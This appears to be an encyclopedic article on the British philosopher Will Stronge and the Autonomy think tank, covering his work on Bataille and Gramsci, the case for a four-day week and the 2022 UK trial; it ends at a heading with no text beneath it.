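# Will Stronge, from philosophy researcher to co-founder of the Autonomy think tank

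## Training in philosophy and the book on Georges Bataille, up to 2017

Will Stronge is a British philosophy researcher who co-founded the think tank Autonomy, now called the Autonomy Institute, in 2017 and is its chief executive. Most of his public work concerns how much people work and whether they need to. In 2025 he published the book *Post-work* with the theorist Helen Hester.

Stronge trained in continental philosophy, the tradition that runs from Kant's German and French successors to twentieth-century thinkers such as Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze. His politics are post-work. Adherents of post-work theory and politics criticise modern work itself, not only bad jobs, and propose a society organised less around it. They usually support a shorter working week and a basic income. A shorter working week reduces full-time hours, usually to four days or 32 hours, without reducing pay.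 A basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or duty to work.

### Bristol, Kingston and Brighton

Stronge described his education to Amelia Horgan (2023) in the interview *Will Stronge*, for the think tank Common Wealth. He took a BA in Bristol, where his teachers included the philosopher Iain Hamilton Grant, then an MA at Kingston and a doctorate at Brighton. He said philosophy in Bristol was partly an offshoot of the 1990s Warwick department, home of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with science fiction and writing about computers. The students didn't know this at the time, but their eccentric reading list included Deleuze's very partisan book on Nietzsche, which their teachers gave them "as if that were a normal textbook on Nietzsche". Between Kingston and Brighton his interest moved to political theory, and then to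 politics itself.

Techne, a doctoral training partnership, lists "2016" beside the University of Brighton in its *Will Stronge profile* and gives the working title of Stronge's thesis as "What is an intellectual? Foucault, Gramsci and social function". The year is probably when he joined the scheme. Brighton awarded him the PhD in December 2020 for *Hegemony and Wage Labour in the UK*, supervised by Mark Devenney and Clare Woodford. Bloomsbury, which published his 2017 book on Georges Bataille, therefore correctly described him as a PhD student.

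He also taught, though it is unclear when each post began and ended. He had an e-mail address at the University of the West of England (UWE), in Bristol, by April 2014, and a bookseller's page for the Bataille collection lists him as an associate lecturer in philosophy there and at Brighton. Bloomsbury's own note lists him as an associate lecturer in theology at Chichester. openDemocracy's *Will Stronge* page, which dates from before 2019, also places him at Chichester but gives his subject as philosophy.

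### Bataille and the problem of surplus

Before work became his main subject, Stronge worked on Bataille (1897–1962), a French writer of philosophy, anthropology and pornographic fiction. On 25 April 2014 the UWE philosophy department held a conference on Bataille, *Sovereignty and The Human*, and PhilEvents listed Stronge's address as the contact. The two main speakers, Howard Caygill and Scott Wilson, both came from Kingston, where Stronge took his MA, and both later wrote chapters for his book. It seems very likely that the book grew out of the conference.

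The conference and the book both discuss Bataille's three-volume *The Accursed Share*. Bataille claims that any system, natural or cultural, has surplus energy that it must somehow expend, and that this expenditure defines a society more than anything else does.

If the people of a valley grow a third more grain than they need for food and seed, they can at first use the extra to raise more children and clear more land. Once the land runs out, they have to get rid of the surplus in some other way, such as holding feasts, building a temple, feeding monks who don't farm, or sending an army to war. Two valleys with the same harvest would be very different places to live if one supported monks and the other soldiers, and a study of crop yields would not explain the difference. Bataille's own examples include Aztec human sacrifice, Islamic military conquest, the Buddhist monasteries of Tibet,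 and potlatch, the ceremonies at which chiefs on the Northwest Coast of North America gave away or destroyed wealth.

Bataille called the study of all this "general economy". He considered ordinary economics, with its focus on scarcity and utility, a "restricted" economy that covers a fraction of life. *Hors d'oeuvre*, a piece in the journal *ephemera*, lists waste, pleasure, sex and death as what falls outside that fraction. I think most economists would reply that the theory's weak point is the word "must".

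Bataille's theory is more useful as a way of looking at societies than as a law about them. Almost anything people do with a surplus counts as spending it, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. People also disagree about where need stops and surplus starts.

Stronge edited *Georges Bataille and Contemporary Thought*, published in September 2017. According to Bloomsbury's description, it was the first book to take the whole *Accursed Share* project as its guide. Contributors each chose a theme or passage from the three volumes and developed it in their own way. Caygill wrote on the extinction of the Neanderthals, Oxana Timofeeva on animal freedom, Teresa Pullano on Bataille as a thinker of statehood, and Edia Connole on black metal music and mysticism. The book has twelve chapters, including one by the French art historian Georges Didi-Huberman. Stronge wrote the introduction,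 according to the British Library's record of the book.

Eugene Brennan's chapter is the closest to Stronge's next work. Brennan read Bataille "alongside and against" accelerationism, the view that the way to move beyond capitalism is to speed up technological development and use it for other ends. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who would become very important to Stronge, had published an accelerationist manifesto in 2013.

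Benjamin Noys, a professor of critical theory, praised the collection for taking Bataille seriously as a thinker, while others had celebrated him as a prophet of excess. The praise was an endorsement on the publisher's page rather than a review, and Noys worked at Chichester, where Stronge taught.

Stronge did not mention Bataille when he retraced his path for Horgan. Bataille's work could be linked to the four-day week, since the members of a rich society could choose to spend its surplus on free time, but Stronge did not make that link there. His thesis bibliography also lists no work by Bataille, although this is weak evidence because it omits a book by Kathi Weeks that he discusses in the introduction.

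### The thesis: from intellectuals to wages

In March 2015 Stronge was the contact for another Bristol conference, on Italian theories of biopolitics, meaning the ways in which power manages life itself. The call for papers, which Biopolitica published, included the questions of how the large-scale workings of power relate to its "micro-physics", the small-scale dealings between people, and how the Italian theories relate to Marxism. Both questions recur throughout his doctoral work.

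Stronge began with the figure of the intellectual and with two thinkers. Foucault, one of the two, held that power and knowledge produce each other. In a school examination, for instance, a teacher finds out what pupils know and at the same time ranks and disciplines them. The school then uses the results to help decide how to treat the next year's intake. On this view, people are "as much products of as participants in games of power", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault*. Stronge planned to look for such processes in the university.

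Antonio Gramsci, the other thinker, was an Italian communist and journalist who wrote his *Prison Notebooks* in Mussolini's jails from 1929. His central concept is hegemony, the way a dominant group keeps its position through a mixture of coercion and consent. He borrowed Machiavelli's image of the centaur, half animal and half human, to describe this mixture.

Scholars have long disagreed about how coercion and consent fit together in Gramsci's concept of hegemony. The historian Perry Anderson argued in 1976 that Gramsci contradicted himself, sometimes placing consent in civil society and coercion in the state, and sometimes placing both in the state. Stronge sides with later readers, Kate Crehan and Peter Thomas, who think the contradiction mostly disappears if coercion and consent are not assigned to separate institutions. Police forces, for example, depend on public consent, and private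 companies depend on courts. On this reading, coercion and consent are strategies that occur together everywhere, in proportions that researchers have to establish case by case. This makes Gramsci consistent, but a concept that fits every situation is little help in predicting any of them. Stronge more or less accepts this, calling hegemony an "empty" perspective that historical study has to fill.

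Gramsci's remarks on intellectuals follow a similar pattern. Everyone thinks and has some picture of the world, so in a sense everyone is an intellectual. But occasionally frying an egg does not make someone a cook, and only some people have the *function* of intellectuals in society. They organise and persuade others by spreading a picture of the world that makes an existing order seem natural or helps to undo it. Their position among other people, rather than any special kind of mental activity, therefore marks them out as intellectuals.

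Stronge himself separates the intellectual's function from individuals. Gramsci wrote at length about the press, schools, political parties and the Catholic Church, and Stronge takes him to mean that an organisation can do an intellectual's job. A newspaper shapes what its readers take for granted through the combined labour of reporters, editors and owners, none of whom could do it alone. He complains that Gramsci scholars keep returning to individuals, as Crehan does when she spends many pages on whether Adam Smith was an intellectual in Gramsci's sense. The complaint seems fair, though the wider definition can also include graphic designers and the drafters of immigration law. Calling someone an intellectual in this sense is therefore not very informative until one has shown what effect their work has.

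By 2020 this material filled only part of the first chapter, and the thesis had become mainly about wage labour. Gramsci was fascinated by Ford's factories and the kind of worker they required. Stronge had noticed that Gramsci's best-known successors, including Ernesto Laclau, Chantal Mouffe and Stuart Hall, had written mainly about political language and culture and comparatively little about paid work.

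His argument for putting it back starts from history. People in Britain lost access to land and other means of feeding themselves, a process Marxists call primitive accumulation, and since then most have had to sell their time to live. Stronge calls this a "foundational coercion" that lasts through every change of government. Inside the workplace, an employer who hires someone for eight hours buys their capacity to work, not a fixed amount of work. Managers therefore use the centaur's combination of force and consent to get the work done. They rely on surveillance and discipline, but they also win people over, for example with what the economist Andrew Friedman called "responsible autonomy", which gives workers some status and discretion in return for loyalty.

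Stronge treats wage labour as a "hegemonic structure", which changes slowly, and distinguishes it from "hegemonic projects", the shorter-lived efforts of particular parties and movements. His test case is New Labour, from the mid-1990s to 2010, and he focuses on two of its policies. "Employability" relied on a sort of consent, encouraging people to work on themselves as a kind of promise to future employers. Workfare was coercive because it tied benefits to looking for work.

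Stronge acknowledges that the thesis does not cover social reproduction, the mostly unpaid work of raising, feeding and caring for people, and that it applies poorly to countries such as Mexico or Egypt, where more than half of jobs outside farming are informal. The thesis is also deliberately descriptive. Stronge says he is less concerned with moral criticism than with how and why these relations operate, so a reader could accept all of it and still think the forty-hour week is a good thing.

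### The books that led to a think tank

Stronge's case against work had other sources. He told Horgan that politics became much more interesting from 2015, as it polarised in Britain and abroad, and that he began reading and arguing with his friend Kyle Lewis, who later co-founded Autonomy with him. In about 2013 he had found *The Problem with Work* (2011), by the American political theorist Kathi Weeks, in an Oxfam shop in Bath, but he left it unread for a few years. Weeks argues that waged work is a political arrangement, as open to challenge as any other, although people treat it as a fact of nature and a moral duty. She defends the demands for a basic income and shorter hours both as reforms and as a way of getting people to imagine a life less centred on a job.

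*Inventing the Future* (2015), by Srnicek and Williams, is more of a programme. They think the left has wasted its energy on local and short-lived protest, and they want it to build a long-term project around full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and the decline of the work ethic. They took much of their strategy from Gramsci and Laclau, and studied how free-market economists spent decades building a network of think tanks before any government took up their ideas. In his thesis, Stronge calls their treatment of wage labour brief, "more of a platform from which to spring". He also says that the publisher posted the book to Labour's shadow cabinet.

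The third book was Ivor Southwood's *Non-Stop Inertia* (2011), which Stronge and Lewis read in 2014. Southwood writes about temporary jobs and job-seeking in Britain, partly from his own experience. As the title suggests, he argues that insecure workers are always busy applying, updating and presenting themselves, but get nowhere. Stronge's later account of employability has much in common with the book.

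Stronge also discussed Gramsci's ideas about strategy. Gramsci distinguished a war of movement, a quick assault such as storming a government building, from a war of position, a long siege on many fronts. He thought that in Western countries schools, churches and newspapers protect the state like lines of trenches, so an assault that takes only the front line achieves little. In his view, a movement has to build its own institutions, and it needs a "concrete phantasy", a utopian aim based on a realistic reading of the situation and on what people already want. The institutions Stronge lists include newspapers, parties, schools, trade unions and community councils, and he leaves room for forms that nobody can foresee. He doesn't list think tanks, but he described those discussions of strategy, together with a sense that the future of work was about to become a huge issue, as "the route from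 philosophy to setting up Autonomy".

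## Founding Autonomy and arguing for a shorter working week, 2017 to 2021

Autonomy began in the summer of 2017 as a small non-profit company with no shareholders. Autonomy's own notes, which a program compiled, date both the company and Stronge's directorship to 28 July. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes, lists Stronge, Kyle Lewis and Julian Siravo as the founders. Autonomy's *Our team* page mentions founding only in Lewis's entry. The two accounts probably don't conflict, since the directory got some of its information from Autonomy.

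Lewis, who also has a background in philosophy, and Siravo, an architect and urbanist from Rome, are still directors. Siravo leads Autonomy's work on cities and its Night Time Consultancy. Weeks and Srnicek, whose books helped interest Stronge in the subject of work, sit on the advisory board.

Stronge's title has changed several times. He signed *Exploring our latent potential*, a 2018 essay with the economist Danielle Guizzo Archela, as "co-founder and director", and *A four-day working week is common sense*, published in The Guardian in 2019, as co-director. By 2021 newspapers called him director of research, and he is now chief executive. On Think Tanks listed four leaders of Autonomy in 2024 and only Stronge in 2025.

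Autonomy's funders are hard to identify because it files the brief, unaudited accounts that British law allows small companies, which don't list income or grants. Its non-profit status in the United States makes it easier for American foundations to support it. Its consultancy team helps employers shorten their working week, so it has a commercial interest in a policy it researches and campaigns for.

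### Why people still work long hours

Stronge's philosophical training is easiest to see in an early paper for Autonomy's series, *Keynes, Foucault and the 'disciplinary complex'* (Guizzo and Stronge, 2018). The paper starts from the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century, living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Living standards have risen roughly as he predicted, but working hours are still far longer than he expected.

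In a book about Keynes's essay, Robert and Edward Skidelsky had offered three possible reasons: people enjoy work, something compels them to do it, or they always want more money. Guizzo and Stronge choose compulsion, which they describe as a "disciplinary complex" of ideas about work and practices at work that support each other.

The main idea is the work ethic. Max Weber's Protestants saw work as a calling from God, and employees today hear that a job is the way to self-fulfilment and status. The practices include surveillance, targets and control over shifts. Guizzo and Stronge cite a study of two large retailers, one American and one British, where managers punished staff by changing their schedules. Someone who needs thirty hours next week to pay the rent has good reason to keep the manager happy, even if the manager never threatens them. Together, the ideas and practices produce people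 who are always working on their own "employability", even when out of a job.

Guizzo and Stronge call this a partial explanation, and it seems better at explaining why people put up with long hours than why hours stopped falling. They quote figures showing that the average working week fell from 64.3 hours in 1870 to 47.8 in 1929, and from 45.4 in 1950 to 36.3 in 2000. The decline slowed by about a third, from roughly 17 minutes a year in the earlier period to 11 in the later one. But factory discipline was already strict in 1900, when hours were falling quickly, so discipline could explain the slowdown only if it had since become stronger or more effective. Guizzo and Stronge suggest that it has spread into life outside work, but they have no measure of it over time.

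Robert Skidelsky later gave an explanation that fits the dates better. His review *How to achieve shorter working hours*, published in September 2019, shows that full-time hours in Britain fell until about 1980 and then levelled off. After 1980, unions lost much of their power and productivity growth weakened. He also thinks Keynes overlooked how much people care about earning as much as their neighbours. The disciplinary complex could still be part of the reason workers without strong unions find it hard to ask for time off.

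### The 2019 report

In their 2018 essay, Stronge and Guizzo Archela used the idea to argue for a basic income, free basic services or a higher minimum wage, and ideally all three, so that people could afford to turn down bad jobs. They also wanted workers to receive some of the gains from automation as free time.

Much of this went into *The Shorter Working Week*, a 95-page report that Autonomy published in February 2019. Stronge and Harper (2019) edited it with members of the 4 Day Week Campaign, and the contributors included Guizzo, Lewis and Helen Hester. The editors begin by pointing out that the nine-to-five, five-day week has been the norm for only about fifty years. People won it through politics and could win a shorter one the same way. If the change were left to individuals, only those who could afford a pay cut would work less, so Stronge and Harper want shorter hours for everyone,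 with as little loss of pay as possible.

That condition makes productivity the most important part of the case. An employer who cuts the week from 40 hours to 32 without cutting pay needs output per hour to rise by 25% to get the same work for the money. Stronge and Harper have plenty of evidence that tired people work less well. In one study, call-centre agents took longer over each call as their hours went up. But while it is easy to show that output per hour rises somewhat when hours fall, it is much harder to show that it rises enough to make up for the lost hours.

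Their most impressive case is a group of Toyota service centres in Gothenburg, where mechanics moved to six-hour shifts and produced 114% of their former output in 30 hours instead of 40, or 52% more per hour. However, the figures come from the managing director, as reported in a newspaper, and the centres also reduced breaks and ran two shifts a day, which kept the machines in use for longer.

Nurses at Svartedalen, a care home in the same city, also went down to six-hour days. They took less sick leave and organised 85% more activities for residents. But the home had to hire the equivalent of about 15 extra full-time staff at public expense, so the experiment does not show that shorter hours pay for themselves. It is good evidence, though, that a city can buy better care and healthier nurses at a fairly low price, about £1 million over 23 months.

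Another of their examples is Britain's three-day week of 1974, when the government rationed electricity during a miners' dispute. According to Skidelsky, working time fell by 40% but output fell by only 10 to 20%, which means that output per hour rose by between a third and a half. It would have had to rise by two thirds to keep output at its previous level. Employers mostly attributed the extra effort to fear that firms would close, which few people would want to use as the basis for a policy.

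Stronge and Harper also rely on the economist John Pencavel's study of munitions workers in the First World War, and say that output began to suffer at 35 hours a week. This looks like a mistake, because Pencavel put the threshold at about 49 hours and found that output was roughly proportional to hours below that. If the same held in a modern workplace, going from 40 hours to 32 would reduce output by a fifth. But shell-making is a poor guide to office work, so the study is weak evidence either for or against a shorter week there.

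#### The comparison with Germany

The argument that attracted the most attention compares working hours and wealth across countries. Germans, Norwegians and the Dutch work relatively short hours and are rich, while Greeks work long hours and are poorer. British output per hour was 26.7% below Germany's, and Stronge and Harper say Germans could therefore stop work at Thursday lunchtime and still produce as much as the British do by the end of Friday.

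The calculation is nearly right. If a German worker produces 100 units a day, a British worker with the same hours produces 73.3, or 366.5 in five days. The German reaches that total in just under 3.7 days, which on a nine-to-five schedule is about twenty past two on Thursday. The New Statesman reversed the comparison and reported that Germany was 26.7% more productive than Britain. The correct figure for that comparison is about 36%, because 100 is 36% more than 73.3.

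The example does not show why German workers produce more per hour. Stronge and Harper concede that there is no clear line of causation, but they then ask whether Britain should follow Greece and Japan or Germany and the Netherlands, a question that only makes sense if short hours help to make a country rich. Wealth could easily be the cause of shorter hours instead, because people who earn enough may prefer time to more money. Skidelsky describes a German rail union that let members choose between higher pay and more leave in 2017. Of those members, 56% took six extra days of holiday because they felt their wages were already high enough. He adds that low-paid workers could not make that trade.

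A third factor might also produce both wealth and free time. Germany had 170 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees when Britain had 33, and its unions bargain for whole industries. The difference in hours is also smaller than it looks. Full-time employees in Britain usually worked 42.5 hours a week in 2018, against an EU average of 41.2, and Germany was close to that average. Stronge and Harper use figures for annual hours, which also depend on how many people work part-time and how much holiday workers get.

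The comparison is good evidence against the idea that a rich country needs long hours, but it only weakly supports the claim that Britain would become more productive by working less.

#### Health, women's work and the climate

The case on health is stronger. Stronge and Harper describe a Swedish trial of 33 workplaces in 2005–6, in which researchers randomly chose 17 to go from eight hours a day to six on full pay. Over 18 months, the staff on shorter days slept better and reported less stress and tiredness, and most of the benefits carried over to their days off. Because the selection was random, the difference is unlikely to come from healthier or happier workplaces volunteering for shorter days. However, the results rely on self-reports from workers who knew which group they were in, and the workplaces again had money to hire replacements.

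The Swedish evidence is also about shorter days, whereas the 2019 report is mainly about a four-day week. Stronge and Harper connect the two with research on holidays. In one study, the benefits of a short break had disappeared three days after people got home. In another, burnout was back to its old level after three weeks. They conclude that people need regular rest, which a three-day weekend would provide, more than occasional long breaks.

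Stronge and Harper base their argument about gender on the fact that British women did 74% of the childcare in 2015 and averaged 26 hours a week of unpaid domestic work. A full-time job on top of that amounts to a second shift, so many women work part-time for lower hourly pay and with worse prospects. If everyone's full-time job took 30 hours, more women could have one, and men would have more time to do their share at home. Stronge and Harper acknowledge that men might not do it, citing a study in which men with employed partners did no more housework than other men, and they call shorter hours necessary but insufficient. They also propose 18 weeks of leave for fathers that a family loses if the father doesn't take it.

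The environmental argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for a shorter week. Stronge and Harper cite Swedish research in which 1% less working time went with 0.8% lower greenhouse gas emissions, and estimate that cutting working time by 20%, with a four-day week, would lower emissions by 16%. But most of the effect in that research came from people earning less and therefore buying less, and under Autonomy's plan they would earn the same. If productivity rose enough to maintain output and pay, as the economic argument requires, people could buy as much as before, and emissions would have to fall through fewer commutes and people using the extra time to cook or cycle. These changes may lower emissions, but there is no reason to expect a 16% reduction.

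#### Automation and the plan for 2025

Stronge and Harper call automation both a threat and a promise. They quote the consultancy PwC's forecast that 30% of British jobs would be at high risk by the early 2030s, and a better-known estimate of nearly half by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They apply the second figure to Britain, although Frey and Osborne calculated it for the United States. They also take seriously the economists who doubt that mass unemployment will follow and who expect middle-income jobs to disappear while badly paid and well-paid ones multiply.

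Stronge and Harper's main point, which does not depend on any forecast, is that an employer who buys a machine that halves the work can either halve everyone's hours or sack half the staff. They therefore propose a body called Automation UK, with unions, government and business on its board, to help firms invest in technology in return for agreements to cut hours without cutting pay. They cite the Ministry of Technology, which existed from 1964 to 1970, as a precedent. One of their case studies is a deal between the Communication Workers Union and Royal Mail. After the company began to automate parcel sorting, the union won a promise to reduce the working week from 39 hours to 35 by 2022, with no cut in pay.

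The other proposals include unions that bargain for whole sectors, a right to take a pay rise as time off, six more bank holidays and trials in the public sector. A new Ministry of Labour would oversee a legal limit on working hours that fell every year, until the full-time week reached 32 hours in 2025. This was much faster than the post-war rate of reduction. The New Economics Foundation, another think tank that supports shorter hours, estimated that at the post-war rate the full-time week would have been about 34 hours in 2019 and 30 by 2040, a fall of four hours in 21 years. Stronge and Harper wanted a larger fall in six years, starting from a longer week.

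Stronge and Harper knew that a law alone could go wrong. When France introduced a 35-hour week from 1998, some employers made up the lost time by cutting out breaks and conversation and managing the remaining hours more strictly. They suggest that occupational health specialists should help prevent this, which is a rather small answer, especially from an editor who had written a paper on how employers discipline their staff.

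### McDonnell, Skidelsky and the 32-hour pledge

The report attracted interest in the Labour Party straight away. John McDonnell, the shadow chancellor, called it "a vital contribution to the growing debate" in an endorsement on Autonomy's launch page, *The shorter working week*. The New Statesman described it as the most detailed and persuasive case so far for a four-day week. Most of the other endorsements came from people who were already sympathetic, including union officials, Green and left-wing politicians, and Srnicek.

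At the end of 2018, McDonnell had already asked Skidelsky to look into legislation on working hours. Skidelsky did so unpaid, on condition that he remained politically independent. He agreed with Autonomy that people should work less and that new machines alone would not make this happen, but he said more than Autonomy did about what could go wrong. In a survey of about a thousand employees in France, 59% said that shorter hours had improved their daily lives, while 13% said the opposite. Almost a third felt more stressed at work. Skilled workers could often choose when to take their time off, whereas many unskilled workers got less predictable shifts. Hospitals couldn't find enough nurses to fill the gaps, so their existing nurses worked harder.

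Skidelsky concluded that a single rule for the whole economy would cause trouble in some sectors. Most of the firms that had moved to a four-day week without cutting pay were in marketing, consultancy or accounting, where staff can finish a project sooner if they organise it better. A restaurant in Nottingham that closed for an extra day attracted more experienced chefs but lost over £100,000.

Stronge responded in The Guardian on 12 September 2019, the day the review came out. He welcomed it as a sign that the debate had moved from whether to reduce hours to how to do it, but he thought its target of a 35-hour week over ten years was too modest and doubted its plan for a state job guarantee. He wanted a four-day week within a decade, a basic income and more say for workers over new technology. He did not address Skidelsky's evidence that the same reduction in hours can help an accountant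 and hurt a nurse.

Later that month McDonnell promised the Labour conference a 32-hour week within ten years, with no loss of pay. David Spencer welcomed the goal in *Four-day work week is a necessary part of human progress*. Mark Beatson, an economist at the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, explained that the plan was milder than the headlines suggested, because Labour did not intend to ban longer weeks. It would strengthen collective bargaining and set up a Working Time Commission, which could recommend more paid holiday if hours weren't falling fast enough.

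Beatson objected that extra leave does little for people who do unpaid overtime to get through the same workload, and that a recession might make workers want money more than time. His main objection was that the plan assumed productivity gains that Britain was not making. A simple calculation supports him on this point. On the lower of the two official measures that Skidelsky gives, full-time employees worked 37.1 hours a week. To cut that to 32 without losing output, hourly productivity would have to grow by about 1.5% a year for ten years, with nothing left over for pay rises. It had grown by 0.4% a year since 2008. At that rate, ten years of growth would allow a cut of about an hour and a half. Stronge could reply that shorter hours would raise productivity, but the evidence in his report is too thin to show that they would raise it by enough.

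Labour put the 32-hour target in its manifesto and lost the December 2019 election heavily. McDonnell left the shadow cabinet the following spring. Labour returned to government in 2024 on a manifesto without such a target. Stronge and his colleagues later put much of their effort into working with employers willing to try shorter hours, as in the British trial of 2022.

### *Overtime* and the objection from the left

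Lewis and Stronge restated the case in *Overtime: Why We Need a Shorter Working Week*, a short book that Verso published in 2021. They treat time as a political question. Most people have to spend much of their lives working for someone else, and Lewis and Stronge argue that the left should again make shorter hours a central demand, as the labour movement did in the nineteenth century. They trace the history of that demand and draw on political and economic thinkers to defend it. Their main reason for working less is freedom, which would still be a reason if productivity didn't rise.

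Spencer (2022) supports a four-day week but makes one of the more serious criticisms of it. In *A Four-Day Working Week*, he cites Stronge and Harper's report and warns campaigners against falling back on a "business case" for shorter hours. If they promise employers the same output in less time, they may neglect workers' bargaining power and the quality of the work. He also worries that the campaign could draw attention away from higher pay, which many workers need more.

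The criticism applies to about half of the 2019 report. Stronge and Harper tell employers that long hours make no business sense, but they also want much stronger unions, which is roughly what Spencer asks for. But the business argument is hard to reconcile with the disciplinary complex. Guizzo and Stronge had described targets, monitoring and self-improvement as ways of controlling people at work, and these are also the obvious tools for a manager who has to get five days' work out of four.

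Low-paid workers may have the most reason to be wary of a shorter working week. According to a digest in The Political Quarterly, about a third of British workers want shorter hours, and roughly one in nine would accept less pay to get them. Others want more hours because they can't live on what they earn, and a four-day week can look like a threat to them.

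## Trials of shorter hours, basic income and AI projections, 2022 to 2024

At the start of 2022 Autonomy and two partners began recruiting British employers for a six-month trial of shorter hours on full pay. The partners were the 4 Day Week Campaign, whose members had helped edit the 2019 report, and 4 Day Week Global, a non-profit founded by Andrew Barnes and Charlotte Lockhart, who had moved their own firm to a four-day week. The trial could test the weakest claim in the 2019 report, that staff can do five days' work in four.

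### The British trial of 2022

Seventy employers signed up and 61 went ahead, with about 2,900 staff between them. The most common reason for pulling out was not being ready, though two employers decided shorter hours weren't right for them. About two thirds of the firms had 25 or fewer employees, and many were marketing agencies or professional services firms. The trial also included a fish and chip shop, a brewery and a housing association with about 250 staff.

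After two months of workshops and mentoring, the trial ran from June to December. Employers could design their own version as long as they kept pay at 100% and gave staff a "meaningful" reduction in hours. Some closed every Friday. Others gave half the staff Monday off and the other half Friday, and at a seasonal restaurant staff worked an average of 32 hours a week over the year.

*The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) reported the findings. Autonomy had a commercial interest in the policy it was now helping to evaluate, but outside academics collected much of the data. Juliet Schor's team at Boston College emailed the surveys directly to staff so that employers would not see individual answers, and researchers at Cambridge led 58 interviews.

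The averages below come from people who answered both the first and the last survey, about 70% of those who answered the first.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 38 | 34 |
| Days worked per week | 4.86 | 4.52 |
| Burnout (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.34 |
| Work stress (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 2.74 |
| Satisfaction with life (0 to 10) | 6.69 | 7.56 |
| Satisfaction with time (0 to 10) | 5.28 | 7.51 |

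Of the 61 employers, 56 (91.8%) carried on with the four-day week when the trial ended. Lewis and colleagues round this to 92%, while Stronge told Horgan 91%, apparently dropping the decimal. Eighteen of the 61 (30%) had made the change permanent. Of the five that did not carry on with the four-day week, two were still trying out shorter hours in some form and three had paused.

The table also shows that the typical participant's hours fell by four, not the eight of a true four-day week, partly because some people still did a bit of work on their day off. Doing the same work in 34 hours instead of 38 requires staff to produce about 12% more per hour, less than half the 25% required by a cut from 40 hours to 32. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, an Oxford economist, suggested in Reuters' *Making the four-day week work for Britain* (2023) that a 10% gain was a more realistic aim for most firms than 20%,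 and the trial fits that suggestion fairly well.

The businesses' performance is harder to judge because they kept such different records that the researchers could not use a common measure of productivity. The researchers asked for revenue instead, which rose by 1.4% from the start to the end of the trial at the 23 firms with usable figures. Lewis and colleagues mention no adjustment for inflation, and prices in Britain rose by about 4% over those six months, so real revenue may have fallen slightly.

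They also report a much larger increase of 35% at a separate set of 24 firms, comparing the trial with an earlier period, usually the same months of 2021. Many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic then, so it would be a mistake to credit the day off with most of that growth. The report's summary also describes a 57% fall in resignations and a 65% fall in sick and personal days as significant, but Lewis and colleagues later say that they cannot call either fall statistically significant.

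Managers mostly tried to get the extra output from shorter meetings, fewer e-mails and some automation. Brewers kept phone timers running in their pockets to measure how long each step took. Sixty-two percent of staff said their pace of work had increased, although average scores for work intensity hardly changed. The brewery's manager thought people were busier but less stressed, because stress came from a lack of control.

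That may well be true of a small brewery where staff helped plan the change, but it was less true of a larger company that had prepared little, where employees described a battle to get through their to-do lists. Some employers also made the day off conditional on performance targets, and one administrator's team had to start late because a senior manager thought its figures were too low. In these cases the day off became a means of discipline, much as one might have expected from Stronge's 2018 paper with Guizzo.

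The trial supported the 2019 report's doubts about housework. The time men spent looking after children rose by 27%, compared with 13% for women, but the division of housework stayed almost exactly the same.

### What volunteers can show

A trial like this can show that a four-day week is workable for some firms and extremely popular with their staff. It can't show how an average employer would fare, because these employers volunteered. Without a comparison group, it also can't show how much of the improvement came from shorter hours rather than the season, the economy or novelty. Staff who wanted to keep the extra day off also had a reason to answer positively. Sanders (2023), in *Findings from four-day work week trial*, thought it reasonable to expect some gain in wellbeing but questioned how much confidence the results deserved.

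Stronge told Horgan that a four-day week can go wrong where relationships are "fraught", with managers who disagree among themselves or with their staff. Such firms are probably the least likely to volunteer for a trial, which makes the problem with relying on volunteers worse. He regards pilots as one route alongside government policy and union action, and says they won't change society by themselves.

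Pignon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Making It Stick*, found that a year after the trial at least 54 of the 61 firms (89%) still had the policy and at least 31 (51%) had made it permanent. Staff were less happy where their employer gave only a weak guarantee of the day off, because they couldn't make plans for it.

In 2025, Wen Fan, Schor and their colleagues published better evidence on wellbeing, from trials in several countries. According to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, burnout among 2,896 employees at 141 organisations fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, while it barely changed among 285 employees in a comparison group. The comparison makes it much less likely that burnout would have fallen anyway. But the organisations had again volunteered, and Fan and her colleagues think their estimate is probably too large.

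In July 2025, Stronge defended the trials against Kauhanen, a critic who wanted control groups and preferably random selection. Stronge, Burchell and Frayne (2025), in *Critics of shorter working week trials consistently miss the mark*, reply that pilots in Portugal, Germany and North America did have control groups, and that wellbeing improved only in the firms that reduced their hours. That reply is well supported, but their case against random selection is less convincing. They argue that random trials belong mostly in laboratories, because no two companies are alike enough to compare, and that nobody has offered them a workable design.

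Stronge's 2019 report had described a randomised trial of six-hour days in Sweden. Autonomy could also have randomly chosen half of its 61 volunteer companies to start six months later. Random selection removes the need to match each company with a similar one, because differences between companies tend to even out across the two groups. Each group would have had only about thirty companies, all of them volunteers, but the result would have been much more persuasive.

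### A basic income for thirty people

In 2023 Autonomy proposed what Stronge hoped would be England's first basic income trial. Cleo Goodman of Autonomy designed it with Northumbria University and residents of Jarrow, in north-east England, and a part of London. Fifteen people in each place would receive £1,600 a month for two years. The payments would total £1,152,000, excluding the cost of running and studying the trial.

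Stronge considered £1,600 close to the maximum for a basic income, and he wanted it that high to find out what a full basic income would do. His choice follows from his 2018 argument that a basic income should let people turn down bad jobs. He thinks the British benefits system does the opposite, making life outside work intolerable so that people will take any job they can get. A payment of £300 a month might relieve some hardship, but it would let hardly anyone refuse a job.

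The high payment also makes the trial a poor guide to a national policy. Giving £19,200 a year to each of Britain's roughly 54 million adults would cost about £1 trillion before any savings or extra tax, nearly as much as the government spends in total. Thirty people could tell researchers a lot about how they used the money and whether they felt freer, but not what would happen to wages or rents if everyone received it. Participants who know the money will stop after two years also have good reason to keep jobs they might otherwise leave.

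In July 2023 Stronge was discussing the trial with several philanthropic funders and said he hoped it would go ahead. Nobody seems to have funded it since.

### *GPT-4 (Day Week)*

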